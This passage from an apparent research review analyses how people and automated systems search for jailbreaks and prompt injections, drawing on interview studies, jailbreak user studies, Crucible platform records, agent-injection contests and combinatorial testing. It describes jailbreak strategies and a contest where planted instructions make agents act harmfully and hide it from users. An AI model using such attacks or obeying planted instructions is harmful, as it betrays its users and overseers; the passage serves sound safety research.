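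Chan and colleagues' designers kept fine-tuning, which also seems to contradict the finding that people abandon local improvement too early. The NK experiments may explain this, because they also showed that people stay close to their current design when they are succeeding. Someone who keeps making small gains has little reason to look elsewhere, even with plenty of time to do so.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to take large or small steps, or gave them the same task with different budgets. The clearest evidence on cause and effect comes from the slider programs, and it covers only searches of ten trials.

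## Interviews and user studies: how red-teamers choose their next attempt

The slider experiments recorded every setting that a person tried. The evidence on red-teamers is less precise, and much of it comes from asking them how they work. Most say they use trial and error, borrow a lot from other people and keep few records. A user study also found that small changes to a refused request tend to fail, and that experienced people usually start with something that has already worked for somebody else.

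### What red-teamers say about their search

Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method from sociology for subjects that nobody has described well yet. Researchers who use it build a theory from what people tell them instead of testing a hypothesis. They start analyzing after the first interview and use the analysis to decide what to ask next. Inie and colleagues' first interview led them to ask participants to attack a model on screen while thinking aloud. They attached 265 different labels to more than 2,000 passages from 27 hours of video, grouped the labels into 16 categories, and worked out how the categories were related. They stopped at 28 people, when new interviews no longer added much.

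This process produced the 12 strategies and 35 techniques. They fall into five groups: changes to the language or format of a request, persuasion, imagined worlds, fiction and role-play, and tricks that exploit how models work.

Few participants planned their attacks in detail. Participants most often called the activity "prompt engineering", but Inie and colleagues rejected the term, partly because engineering suggests more planning than most participants described. One participant compared the work to hacking at something with a machete. This participant would wonder whether a model would do a certain thing, then end up spending an hour or two trying variations. Most amateurs spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. They stopped when the output was good enough, which Simon called satisficing.

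Several of the techniques are familiar search moves. Participants sent the same prompt again, reworded it, or increased the randomness of the model's replies. They also opened new conversations, because a model that has gone off in the wrong direction tends to stay there. Opening a new conversation is a restart, like starting a new climb from another design. One participant looked for the faults in each reply and worked backwards to fix them individually. This resembles one-change search, although someone working this way may still fix several faults in one attempt.

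The participant who spoke of not getting stuck in local maxima was unusual in picturing the model as a landscape. Participants most often pictured it as a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to avoid. That picture suits looking for one way in better than looking for every weakness.

Systematic testing was rarer. One participant described a grid with 10 to 20 lines of attack on one axis and attributes such as race, gender and age on the other. With 15 lines of attack and seven attributes, the grid has 105 cells, and the share of cells a tester has tried is a simple measure of coverage. Testing every cell is a full factorial experiment, like those Frey and colleagues collected, so it can reveal interactions, such as a line of attack that fails for six attributes but works for the seventh. A tester who tried all 15 lines on one attribute, and then the best line on the other six, would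 need only 21 attempts but could easily miss such an interaction.

Another participant kept a spreadsheet of how different models performed. But most had no organised record of their prompts or the replies, and many thought they should keep one. A poor memory for past trials probably makes a search harder, as it seemed to in Frey and Hirschi's gauge tasks. Professionals were not always more systematic. One team had an academic framework for attacking AI systems, but when it turned to language models it started over and did what people on Twitter were doing.

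Some participants got better feedback by giving a model secret instructions of their own. They could then check whether a reply really revealed those instructions.

Researchers use grounded theory to map the range of what people do, so Inie and colleagues mostly avoided exact counts. Their interviews cannot establish how often people used a strategy or how often it worked. People also describe their own methods imperfectly. An experienced red-teamer who talks about magic and intuition may be following a pattern that is hard to put into words.

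The sample was also self-selected. Inie and colleagues approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking, and then people whom those participants recommended. People who publish their successes are probably more skilled than average and know one another's prompts, so borrowing may be less common among other red-teamers. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) reports that red-teamers now include company staff, outsourced contractors, gig workers and unpaid volunteers. A contractor working under structured guidelines has less freedom to choose the next attempt than a hobbyist following their curiosity. The models have also changed since the interviews, which took place in December 2022 and January 2023, and many techniques that participants demonstrated no longer work on the most popular models.

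### Small changes to a refused request

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, recorded how 92 people each tried to get GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, to help create a believable fake news story. (This is a different Yu from the one who led the desalination study.) Half the participants were "novices", who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10, and half were "experts", who rated it at 6 or more. Half of each category could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, which made four groups of 23. Participants saw no examples of jailbreaks beforehand. They could make as many attempts as they liked, each in a separate conversation.

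Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply making the request, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. The model refused every time. Twenty-one novices then made small changes to the request, and the model refused those versions too.

This is a harder start than most people had on the sliders. The original request and its close variants all produced the same result, a refusal, so these novices had no good result to stay near. Even the slider students whose early designs all broke a limit could see how much each design had failed by.

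Yu and colleagues scored every reply, with 0 for a refusal and 2 or 3 for a detailed answer. Experts reached the high scores more often. Some novices never got past 0, but other inexperienced people produced successful jailbreaks. Help from ChatGPT made no significant difference to people's best scores (p = 0.12).

Experts also had higher total scores across their attempts. This is harder to interpret, because someone who makes more attempts has more chances to add to the total. The expertise labels are also rough, since participants rated their own knowledge and few rated it 8 or higher.

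The researchers later gave 766 failed prompts from the study, about eight per participant, to an automated system. One language model rewrote each prompt, another scored the target's reply from 1 to 10, and the score guided the next rewrite. The system turned 729 of the prompts (95%) into successful ones. The other 37, which were short, simple requests from the beginning of people's searches, still failed after 100 interactions.

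This suggests that a searcher with enough patience and more detailed feedback than a refusal could have turned most of the failed prompts into successes. People searching the NK landscapes likewise gave up on designs they could still have improved. But the rewrites included kinds of change that Yu and colleagues had found effective in earlier tests, so their result doesn't show what persistence alone would achieve. Someone who has failed eight times may also be right to prefer a fresh start to a hundred rewrites.

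### Imitation as a search strategy

Experienced participants avoided this poor start by imitating existing jailbreak prompts. Yu and colleagues report that 41 experts, or 95.3%, did this to some degree. These figures are inconsistent, since 41 of 46 is 89%, but either way nearly all the experts did it. They often reused keywords from well-known prompts. Novices came up with some of the same strategies independently, and their prompts were more diverse. Novices also found a new way to disguise the purpose of a request, and everyone who used it succeeded at least once.

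Imitation keeps a red-teamer close to something that worked, but whether that makes it local search depends on whether distance is measured from the red-teamer's own previous attempt or from the nearest published prompt. A person who gets a refusal and then pastes in a long published prompt has moved far from their last attempt but no distance from the published one. If they then change a few words, the move is small by both measures.

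Imitation therefore helps a person who wants one success. Copying a prompt lets them reach a distant region in a single trial, when finding it alone might have taken hundreds, and they can then adapt the prompt to the task with small changes.

The same habit makes it harder for a team to find many distinct failures. Suppose ten testers each copy one of three famous prompts and try ten variants of it. All 100 attempts are far from a plain request, but they lie close to three prompts that developers have probably seen. In the group experiments on guessing numbers, people who could see one another's results also converged on similar solutions.

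How much copying narrows the search also depends on what people copy. Inie and colleagues found that specific techniques go out of date sooner than the strategies behind them. A person who copies the exact wording stays close to the original and to any fix the developer has made for it, while someone who takes only the general idea may end up with quite a different prompt. Interview participants described adopting other people's ideas and trying out new ones on them, and one compared the exchange to improvised theatre. In Yu and colleagues' study, participants who used known strategies also varied a great deal in how they carried them out.

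The evidence that imitation made the experts' prompts less diverse is fairly weak. Yu and colleagues judged diversity by reading and sorting the prompts, and they give no figure for it. They suggest that the novices were more original because existing prompts had influenced them less. But the experts may also have succeeded early with a known approach and had less reason to try others. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing published prompts to a random half of a group of novices.

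People who build collections of test prompts also reuse existing material. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. Some created their datasets from scratch, while others repurposed existing ones or drew on people's conversations with models. Repurposing saves work, but testers then send similar attempts to one model after another. The practitioners' professional backgrounds influenced whether they saw red-teaming as exploration or as classification. Someone who sees it as classification may be less inclined to look for failures that have no category yet.

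### How much people change in an ordinary prompt

The most detailed logs of prompt editing come from people trying to make a model work rather than fail. In *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, Desmond and Brachman (2024) used records from 1,712 employees who developed prompts on their company's internal platform in August and September 2023. They closely analysed 57 sessions, which contained 1,523 edits. The employees' tasks included writing code, answering questions and sorting text.

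Most edits were small. Desmond and Brachman scored the similarity of each prompt to the next from 0 (no text in common) to 1 (identical), and most pairs scored between 0.7 and 1. The most common type of edit changed the wording but kept roughly the same meaning. A minority of pairs scored close to 0 because the user had replaced almost the entire prompt. Some of these users may have been working on two prompts at once in separate windows.

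The researchers also counted how many changes people made to a prompt before trying it again. People made one change in 78% of edits and several, usually two, in the other 22%. But about a fifth of all edits came with a change to the model or its settings, so people changed only one thing in most edits, somewhere between 58% and 78%, depending on how much that fifth overlapped with the 22%.

These figures probably overstate how locally people search. Desmond and Brachman chose sessions with at least 20 prompts and frequent edits, and excluded sessions in which the user tried many sample prompts instead of working steadily towards one goal. The excluded users may have searched the most widely. The similarity score is also hard to interpret, because most prompts contained a document, examples or other background material. If this material is long, a user can completely rewrite a one-sentence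 instruction and still get a score close to 1.

About 11% of edits undid or repeated an earlier one. The share was 40% for edits to instructions about what the model should do when it doesn't know an answer. Desmond and Brachman suggest that users may have forgotten what happened the first time or been unsure which edits would help. Someone who has made two edits at once may also need to undo one to find out which had the effect.

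Even a single edit can mislead a person who concludes too much from one reply. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched ten people without AI expertise use a prototype tool to design a chatbot. The participants tried ideas as they thought of them, did little systematic testing, and tended to generalise from single observations, which is risky when a model's replies vary at random.

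Studies of beginning programmers show why a small change in wording may not amount to a new attempt. *Substance Beats Style*, a 2024 study of students who wrote prompts for code, listed the clues a prompt needed for the model to write the right program. Some students got into cycles, in which their edits kept leading back to the same wrong result. These students eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the others.

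About 90% of the edits in these cycles involved missing clues, and 75% only reworded existing clues. Of the 44 searches that escaped a cycle, only seven did so through a trivial edit. In this task, the useful settings were the pieces of information in the prompt, and a student could change many words without changing any of that information.

The students who got stuck resemble the novices who reworded a refused request, because both groups made small edits to a prompt that lacked something essential. The comparison has limits, though, because the students' model was meant to do what they asked and had no safeguards to block their requests. A missing clue is also easier to identify than whatever a failed jailbreak lacks.

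*How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) reports that successful students added an average of only 9.4 words between their first and last prompts, of which 5.4 came in the final edit. The final edit's share may be large partly because it was the only edit for students who succeeded on their second prompt.

### Moving between topics

A red-teamer who has found a failure has to decide whether to look for more like it or try another topic. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) observed this choice directly in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*. Their software let people write tests or ask a language model to suggest some, and sort them into folders by topic. A diagram showed how many tests in each topic the target model had passed and failed.

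Six researchers who had long studied harmful algorithms tried an early version, looking for mistakes in a program that labelled sentences as positive or negative. They began with what they already knew, such as subjects on which language models are often biased. After finding a failure, they tried to explain it and then tested the explanation. One found that the program labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive. The researcher guessed that it would mislabel any sentence that began with good news and ended with bad.

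This is local search, but these researchers stayed near a failure to learn how far it extended, whereas a designer stays near a good result to improve it.

Six people from a technology company then used the improved version for 30 minutes each. Three looked for identity-related bias in another program of the same kind, and three looked for false answers from GPT-3, a model from 2020. They saved about 50 tests each, about half of which were failures. That share may overstate how often the models failed, because at least two participants did not save tests that the model passed.

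Some participants searched deeply and others broadly. One spent much of the session on religion, creating subtopics within subtopics, while others looked briefly at one kind of identity after another. Of those who tested GPT-3, one stayed mainly with questions about travel, and the others started a new topic whenever they found a new kind of failure. Some first ideas came from whatever was at hand. One person began with simple arithmetic because a child's maths textbook was nearby.

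The participants created 27 topics, and only two overlapped, which suggests that a few people working separately can cover quite different parts of the space. The two participants who created the most topics relied heavily on suggestions from the language model. They often noticed a surprising new failure among tests they had requested for another purpose. But no group worked without the software, so the study can't show how much of the variety came from the suggestions.

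One participant's test of arithmetic was a clear case of one-change search. Whenever the model gave the right answer, the participant added another operation, such as "+ 5", to the same sum and asked again. This worked because the question had a natural scale of difficulty and the answer was plainly right or wrong, but a red-teamer trying to get past a refusal usually has no such scale and no such clear result.

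Participants found it hard to decide when they had enough evidence to move on. They also tended to look for tests that supported their explanation of a failure and neglect those that might disprove it. For instance, a person who suspects bias against one religious group should also check whether the program labels neutral sentences about that group correctly. Without that check, the tester may attribute a general weakness to one topic and spend too much time on that topic.

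Rastogi and colleagues note that half an hour is much less time than real auditors have. With three people on each task, the balance between deep and broad search could also reflect who happened to take part. The participants were looking for mistakes in ordinary use, which were easy to find in these models, so they had far more successes to learn from than someone whose attempts are refused.

### The missing measurement

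No published study seems to have measured the distance between red-teamers' successive attempts. Egan and colleagues showed that people using the sliders often change one thing at a time, but for red-teamers this is an inference from what they say in interviews, the novices' small edits and the habits of ordinary users.

Researchers do measure such distances for automated red-teaming. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) used a program to produce new prompts by altering existing ones, and used embeddings to measure how far the new prompts had moved. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the distance between two lists indicates how much the meaning has changed.

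The same method would work for people. Yu and colleagues recorded and timestamped each participant's prompts, so their data could already show how much people changed their prompts after a refusal and after a success. Adding each prompt's distance to the nearest published prompt would help distinguish imitation from small changes to the person's own work.

Such a study would need a baseline. Random designs were the baseline for the sliders, but random text is not a sensible alternative to a prompt. The study could instead compare successive attempts with pairs drawn at random from the same person's session. If successive attempts were much closer together, that would be good evidence of local search. It would not establish one-change search, because a person can make several small changes at once. Testing for that would require someone to impose a list of settings on the attempts and count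 how many changed from one attempt to the next.

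## Records of red-teaming platforms: manual and automated search compared

Public red-teaming platforms record how many attempts people make and how often they succeed. On one large platform, people who used programs solved more challenges than people who typed their attempts by hand. The program users also made about sixty times as many attempts, so it is hard to tell whether they searched better or just tried more often.

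### The Crucible records

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. The attempts span 400 days, from February 2024 to March 2025. Most of the site's 30 language-model challenges ask the player to make a model reveal a secret string. The site checks each solution automatically, so success is much clearer than in most jailbreaking studies. Most of the target models, such as GPT-3.5, are now several generations old, so the success rates are only of historical interest.

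Players could type into a chat window or send attempts from a program, for which the site supplied example code. Mulla and colleagues inferred which method they had used from the pattern of attempts. They divided each player's work on a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. They first applied simple rules, counting a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 attempts, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. A statistical classifier trained on such clear cases then picked out doubtful sessions for two language models to read, and one vote for "automated" was enough. Of the 19,823 sessions, 868 (4.4%) counted as automated.

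The success rates are for user-challenge pairs, each of which covers everything one player did on one challenge. A pair is mixed if it includes both manual and automated sessions.

| Approach | User-challenge pairs | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Mixed | 187 | 63.1% |

Together, the automated and mixed pairs had a success rate of 69.5%, which Mulla and colleagues compare with 47.6%. They also write that 5.2% of users automated their attacks, but that figure is the share of pairs (347 of 6,627).

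### Success per attempt and success per player

Players solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. Only 1.97% of their attempts succeeded, but they made an average of 32 attempts at each challenge.

A few very long searches also lower the success rate per attempt. One user made 37,698 attempts, almost 18% of the total. The hardest challenge received 55,201 attempts, of which 0.03% succeeded. Without that challenge, the overall rate would be about 2.6%. Each of these long runs of failures counts thousands of times in the rate per attempt but only once in the rate per pair.

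Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. This can't be right as stated, because 868 sessions of that length would contain about 410,000 attempts, almost twice the total. The figures match the total if they are averages per user-challenge pair, since 347 × 472.5 + 6,280 × 8.0 is about 214,200. The 5% of pairs that involved automation therefore made about 77% of all attempts.

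The 69.5% and 47.6% thus come from numbers of attempts that differ about sixtyfold. A difference that large can affect the success rate more than the quality of the search does. If each attempt independently had a 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1.6% in eight attempts and 61% in 472.

Counting by attempts reverses the result. Manual players solved one challenge for every 17 attempts, while players who used automation solved one for every 680. This comparison is unfair to automation, because a program can send hundreds of attempts with little effort and its user has little reason to choose each one carefully. A fairer test would compare the share of challenges each group solved within its first ten attempts or first hour of work. The platform's records contain the times and results needed for both.

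### Does automation cause the advantage?

Players chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The results for individual challenges make it unlikely that people automated the easier ones. If manual players had kept their success rate on each challenge but spread their efforts across the challenges as automated players did, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly their actual rate. Two challenges that no manual player solved strongly influence this estimate. Without them, the rates are roughly 54% for manual players and 71% for automated players, so a considerable gap remains on the same challenges.

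Skill and persistence are harder to rule out. Somebody who writes a program to attack a model probably knows more about the subject and cares more about solving the challenge than the average visitor. The groups also differ in persistence partly because of how Mulla and colleagues defined them. A visitor who sends three prompts and leaves counts as a manual player, while a session of more than 1,000 attempts counts as automated. A pair also counts as automated if any one of its sessions does, which becomes more likely the longer a player continues.

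The paper recommends combining human creativity with automation, but mixed pairs did worse than purely automated ones. This doesn't show that mixing is a mistake, because many players who start by hand solve the challenge without needing a program. The mixed group therefore includes many people whose first method had already failed.

Automated players did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, which supports a general advantage for automation. But 17 challenges had fewer than ten automated pairs, so the results for individual challenges are weak evidence about which kinds of task suit programs. The authors also all work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and works in AI red-teaming, so a result favoring automation is convenient for their employer. The paper does discuss several of these weaknesses, including the tendency of hard challenges to attract automation.

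Their claims about speed are less reliable. The paper reports that successful manual players were 5.2 times faster, but its medians of 1.5 and 11.6 minutes differ by a factor of 7.7. On one challenge, manual players were 6.7 times faster by median time, but their average time was 321 hours, compared with 0.6 hours for automated players. The clock ran from the first attempt to the solution, including any breaks, so a few people who came back weeks later could have greatly raised the manual average. For another challenge, the text gives a manual solving time of 167 minutes, but the paper's table lists no manual solutions. Mulla and colleagues also point out that people don't write programs for challenges they can solve by hand in a minute.

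The records therefore show that people who automate succeed more often, but not how much better the same people would do with a program than without one. Measuring that difference would require randomly assigning players to manual or automated search and giving both groups the same number of attempts or hours.

### More trials or wider trials?

Mulla and colleagues attribute the advantage to programs exploring more of the space of possible attacks. But they did not measure coverage, and their main example could equally be a long local search. In that session, a program tried variations on one theme and succeeded on its 614th attempt, well after a person would probably have given up.

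Repeated attempts can greatly raise a method's success rate, even without any variation between them. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which one jailbreaking method seemed to beat another by 89% to 31%. The study counted the first method as successful on a harmful request if any of 392 replies succeeded, but allowed the second only one reply per request, so the two figures are not comparable.

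One study sent 160 plain requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, with the model set to give highly varied replies. At least one reply complied for 83% of the requests. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreaking methods on the same model, with about 50 tries each, and reported 88% for the best method and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, and many of the 160 requests were not very harmful. Even so, repeating a request word for word did about as well as the best jailbreaking method. A study that credits its results to wider search should first show that the search beats repetition with the same number of tries.

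In some tasks, the most successful searcher is not the most varied. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran AI models repeatedly against a computer system with known weaknesses. Gemini Flash-Lite broke in completely on 85% of its runs, but it favoured one kind of entry point and never used one common type of attack. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 56% of its runs and took 98 different paths in 100 runs. If runs are independent, at least one of two runs succeeds 98% of the time for Gemini Flash-Lite and 81% of the time for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini Flash-Lite is therefore the better choice for confirming that a system is vulnerable. GPT-4o-mini probably finds more of the ways in, although two different paths may exploit the same weakness.

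Feedback also helps, separately from the number of trials. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which an attacking model used the same number of queries either in independent attempts or in sequence, seeing the result of each attempt before making the next. Working in sequence, it succeeded at least once on more of the tasks, especially with larger query budgets. The feedback included the target's full response and scores from judging models, so a person who sees only refusals might gain less from working in sequence.

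### What a large crowd covers

If one searcher tends to repeat a successful approach, many searchers might cover more ground. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) was the first large test of this idea for language models. In the study, 324 American crowdworkers were given a short list of example topics and made 38,961 attacks, trying to get Anthropic's early models to behave badly in conversation.

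About 50 people made some 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. The workers earned money for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some used one sentence as a template and changed a couple of words each time. Although this resembles local search, they did it to finish more conversations rather than to improve on a good result.

Ganguli and colleagues mapped the embeddings of the attacks to see what the attacks had in common. The attacks clustered by theme, and one cluster contained 916 attempts to obtain personal information. In a sample of 1,000 attacks, the most common topics were discrimination, offensive language and violence.

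The crowd workers also missed some types of attack. The researchers found no attacks that asked for harmful programs, even though the models had been trained on computer code. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, discovered a successful type of attack that did not appear in the crowd's data. The staff knew the models better than the workers did, and that knowledge may matter more than the number of attempts for finding a new type of failure.

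Successes were also hard to count. The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, but when other people reviewed a sample, their agreement on whether each attack had succeeded was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A much newer contest had similar problems with repetition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition from late 2025. Participants tried to plant instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code, so that an AI agent reading it would do something harmful and hide this from its user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models.

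Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so a version with one changed word still counted as a separate attack. They then grouped successful attacks that were nearly the same. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one person, that had worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. This person covered half the contest's scenarios with what would count as a single distinct trick.

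For every model in the contest, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This total includes successes from reused templates, which raise the count without revealing new kinds of failure. For some models, the total rose faster after participants found a template that worked widely. If only new kinds of failure had counted, growth would probably have slowed as participants used up the easy ones.

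Attacks that beat the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A team that practises on an easy target may therefore collect many failures but learn little about how a harder target fails.

Organisers of public red-teaming exercises try to widen the search by recruiting different kinds of people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises from late 2024. The first, held with the American standards agency NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States. Its 457 participants tested systems for meal planning, travel advice, and film and television information. For the second, held at a security conference, the organisers chose red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the first. In the third, held with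 a Singapore government agency, participants looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that company teams are often too uniform to cover every kind of harm, and that local people recognise problems missing from general lists of risks. This is very plausible for languages, because a tester who speaks only English can't judge whether a reply in Thai is insulting. But the three exercises differed in their tasks, targets and formats, so comparing them cannot show how much a broader pool of testers adds. Selecting the highest scorers for the second exercise may even have favoured people with similar methods. A useful experiment would give a varied group and a uniform one the same task and hours, then count the distinct failures each group finds.

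Public contests have since become routine. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes an academic competition that produced more than 137,000 conversations. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a month-long contest in spring 2025, in which the organisers hid the names of AI agents and invited people from around the world to attack them. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe now recurs, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

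### Human and model red-teamers

On Crucible, people wrote the programs. Language models can now plan and revise attacks themselves. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain why it depends so much on how one counts whether these models find more failures than people do. Open contests attract beginners and people who send the same thing repeatedly, so the average participant is a poor measure of what skilled people can do. Counting attempts can also mislead, because a program may make many times more attempts than a person and still take less time.

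Human and automated success rates are also hard to compare when the number of attempts differs. In one comparison, at least one contestant succeeded in each of 29 scenarios, while an automated search with up to 800 queries succeeded in 69% of them. But the human figure pooled results from up to several hundred people, while the program had one run per scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. Running the program three times per scenario could have raised its rate to as much as 97% if its failures were mostly bad luck, but would have added almost nothing if it failed in the same scenarios every time.

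Studies also measure effort in different units and define success differently. *Render Before Reading* (2026) spent about $20,000 on 144 hours of attacks on AI systems by seven experts. Of their 2,894 attempts, 386 (13%) worked on at least one model, or roughly $52 per success. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) invited 405 people to attack an early version of an Anthropic safeguard. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, though some people got answers to a few. The second target was probably harder, but success there also required ten good answers from one method, so the two results can't be converted to a common rate.

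Giving people and models the same new tasks removes some of these problems. Tang, Janis and colleagues did this in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), using a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 unpublished challenges. The targets were ordinary software, cryptography and websites, so the results apply only indirectly to attacks on AI models. The best autonomous agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It took about a fifth of the time and cost $96 in computing charges.

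This agent was the best of 12 tested, and many of the human players were beginners, so second place is better evidence about typical students than about experts. The students could also use an AI assistant, but they often instructed it badly. Tang and colleagues found that some challenges were hard for people but easy for agents, and others the reverse. A team with both could therefore solve more than either alone, even if the agent had the higher score.

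More capable models also tend to be better attackers. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, using the same four jailbreaking methods and up to 25 attempts. This makes the comparison much fairer than one between players who chose their own budgets. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Against any one target, success followed an S-shaped curve as the gap between the two models' scores changed, and it fell steeply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

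Panfilov and colleagues used these curves to predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. The prediction treats a person as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. But people learn from each other and can use models as tools, so a fixed score is a weak substitute for measuring them. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology than with their scores in science and engineering, so the measure of general ability may partly reflect skill at persuasion. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their scores, probably because of heavy safety training.

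The newest direct comparison comes from OpenAI, where Wallace and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-5.5, called GPT-Red, to attack other models. They tested it against GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The original GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could query the target first. GPT-Red did better still, even when both models had the same number of queries, so training for the task improved on what GPT-5.5 could already do.

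The comparison with people is less exact because the human attacks came from a contest whose participants chose how much effort to spend on each model and scenario, whereas GPT-Red worked systematically on a given target. But the gap is consistent with the trend Panfilov and colleagues found, and by 2026 it would be wrong to assume that people are the stronger attackers on a well-defined task.

Training can also narrow a model's search. In early experiments with only one target, the attacking models often settled on a few strategies. Training against several targets with different weaknesses led them to adapt their attacks to each one.

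OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. That model resisted all the human attacks in the contest data, but GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts. The human attacks were months old and aimed at earlier models, so their failure doesn't show that people could no longer break GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. Their test could not have detected this, because they gave GPT-Red the scenarios and goals in advance and measured only whether it could find an attack that worked.

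## Tests designed to cover a space of failures

Software testers have worked for decades on finding failures that nobody anticipated. They can't run every possible input, so they choose a small set of tests that covers as many different situations as possible. Their results are the clearest evidence on whether deliberately global search finds failures that local search misses.

### All pairs in six tests

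A program with ten on/off settings, A to J, has 1,024 possible combinations. Suppose a tester runs one test with every setting off, then ten more with only one setting on in each. These eleven tests expose any failure that a single setting causes, but they miss any failure that needs two settings on together.

Any two settings can take four pairs of values: both off, both on, only the first on, or only the second on. There are 45 ways to choose two settings, which makes 180 pairs of values. The eleven tests cover 135 and miss the 45 in which both settings are on. The following six tests cover all 180.

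| Test | Settings that are on |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each setting is on in three of the last five tests, and no two settings are on in the same three. Any two groups of three tests out of five overlap, so any two settings are on together at least once. Because the groups differ, each setting is also on at least once without the other, and both are off in test 1.

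Testers call such a set a covering array, and using one to cover all pairs is called pairwise testing. The same ten settings have 960 triples of values, and the eleven one-change tests cover half of them. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) contains an array that covers all 960 in 13 tests. For n settings with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t settings grows in proportion to v^t · log n. It therefore grows slowly as settings are added, but quickly as values are added or the combinations get larger. With 34 switches there are 17 billion possible inputs, but *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* (Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, 2019) reports that 33 tests cover all triples and 85 cover all combinations of four.

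The eleven tests miss so much because each one starts again from the same baseline. Frey and colleagues' adaptive plan avoids this by keeping changes that improve the result, but when a test simply passes, the tester has no improvement to keep.

Covering arrays are worse than one-change tests at showing what caused a failure. If test 2 fails, any of the 45 pairs of values in it could be responsible, whereas a failure in a one-change test points to one setting. The engineers in Savoie and Frey's study had the same difficulty spotting a mistake in results from an array. A tester can use both methods by finding a failure with the array, then changing one setting at a time in the failing test until the failure disappears.

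### How many settings a failure needs

Testing every pair of values is enough only if most failures can be triggered by one or two particular values. To check this for software, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from the development of a NASA system for scientific data. A single value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, at most two values triggered 93%, and at most three triggered 98%.

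The figures for other software differ, but the pattern is similar. In a review of medical device recalls, testing all pairs would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. For a web server, LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that about 40% of failures needed only one condition, 70% needed at most two, and almost 90% needed at most three. No failure in any of these records needed more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. If no failure needs more than t conditions, testing every combination of t conditions is in effect as good as testing everything.

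Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and some of the server and browser reports were ambiguous. The records also contain only failures that somebody noticed, so the most complex failures are the least likely to appear in them. A failure that needs seven on/off settings in particular positions occurs in one of every 128 random combinations, and much less often if each setting has many values.

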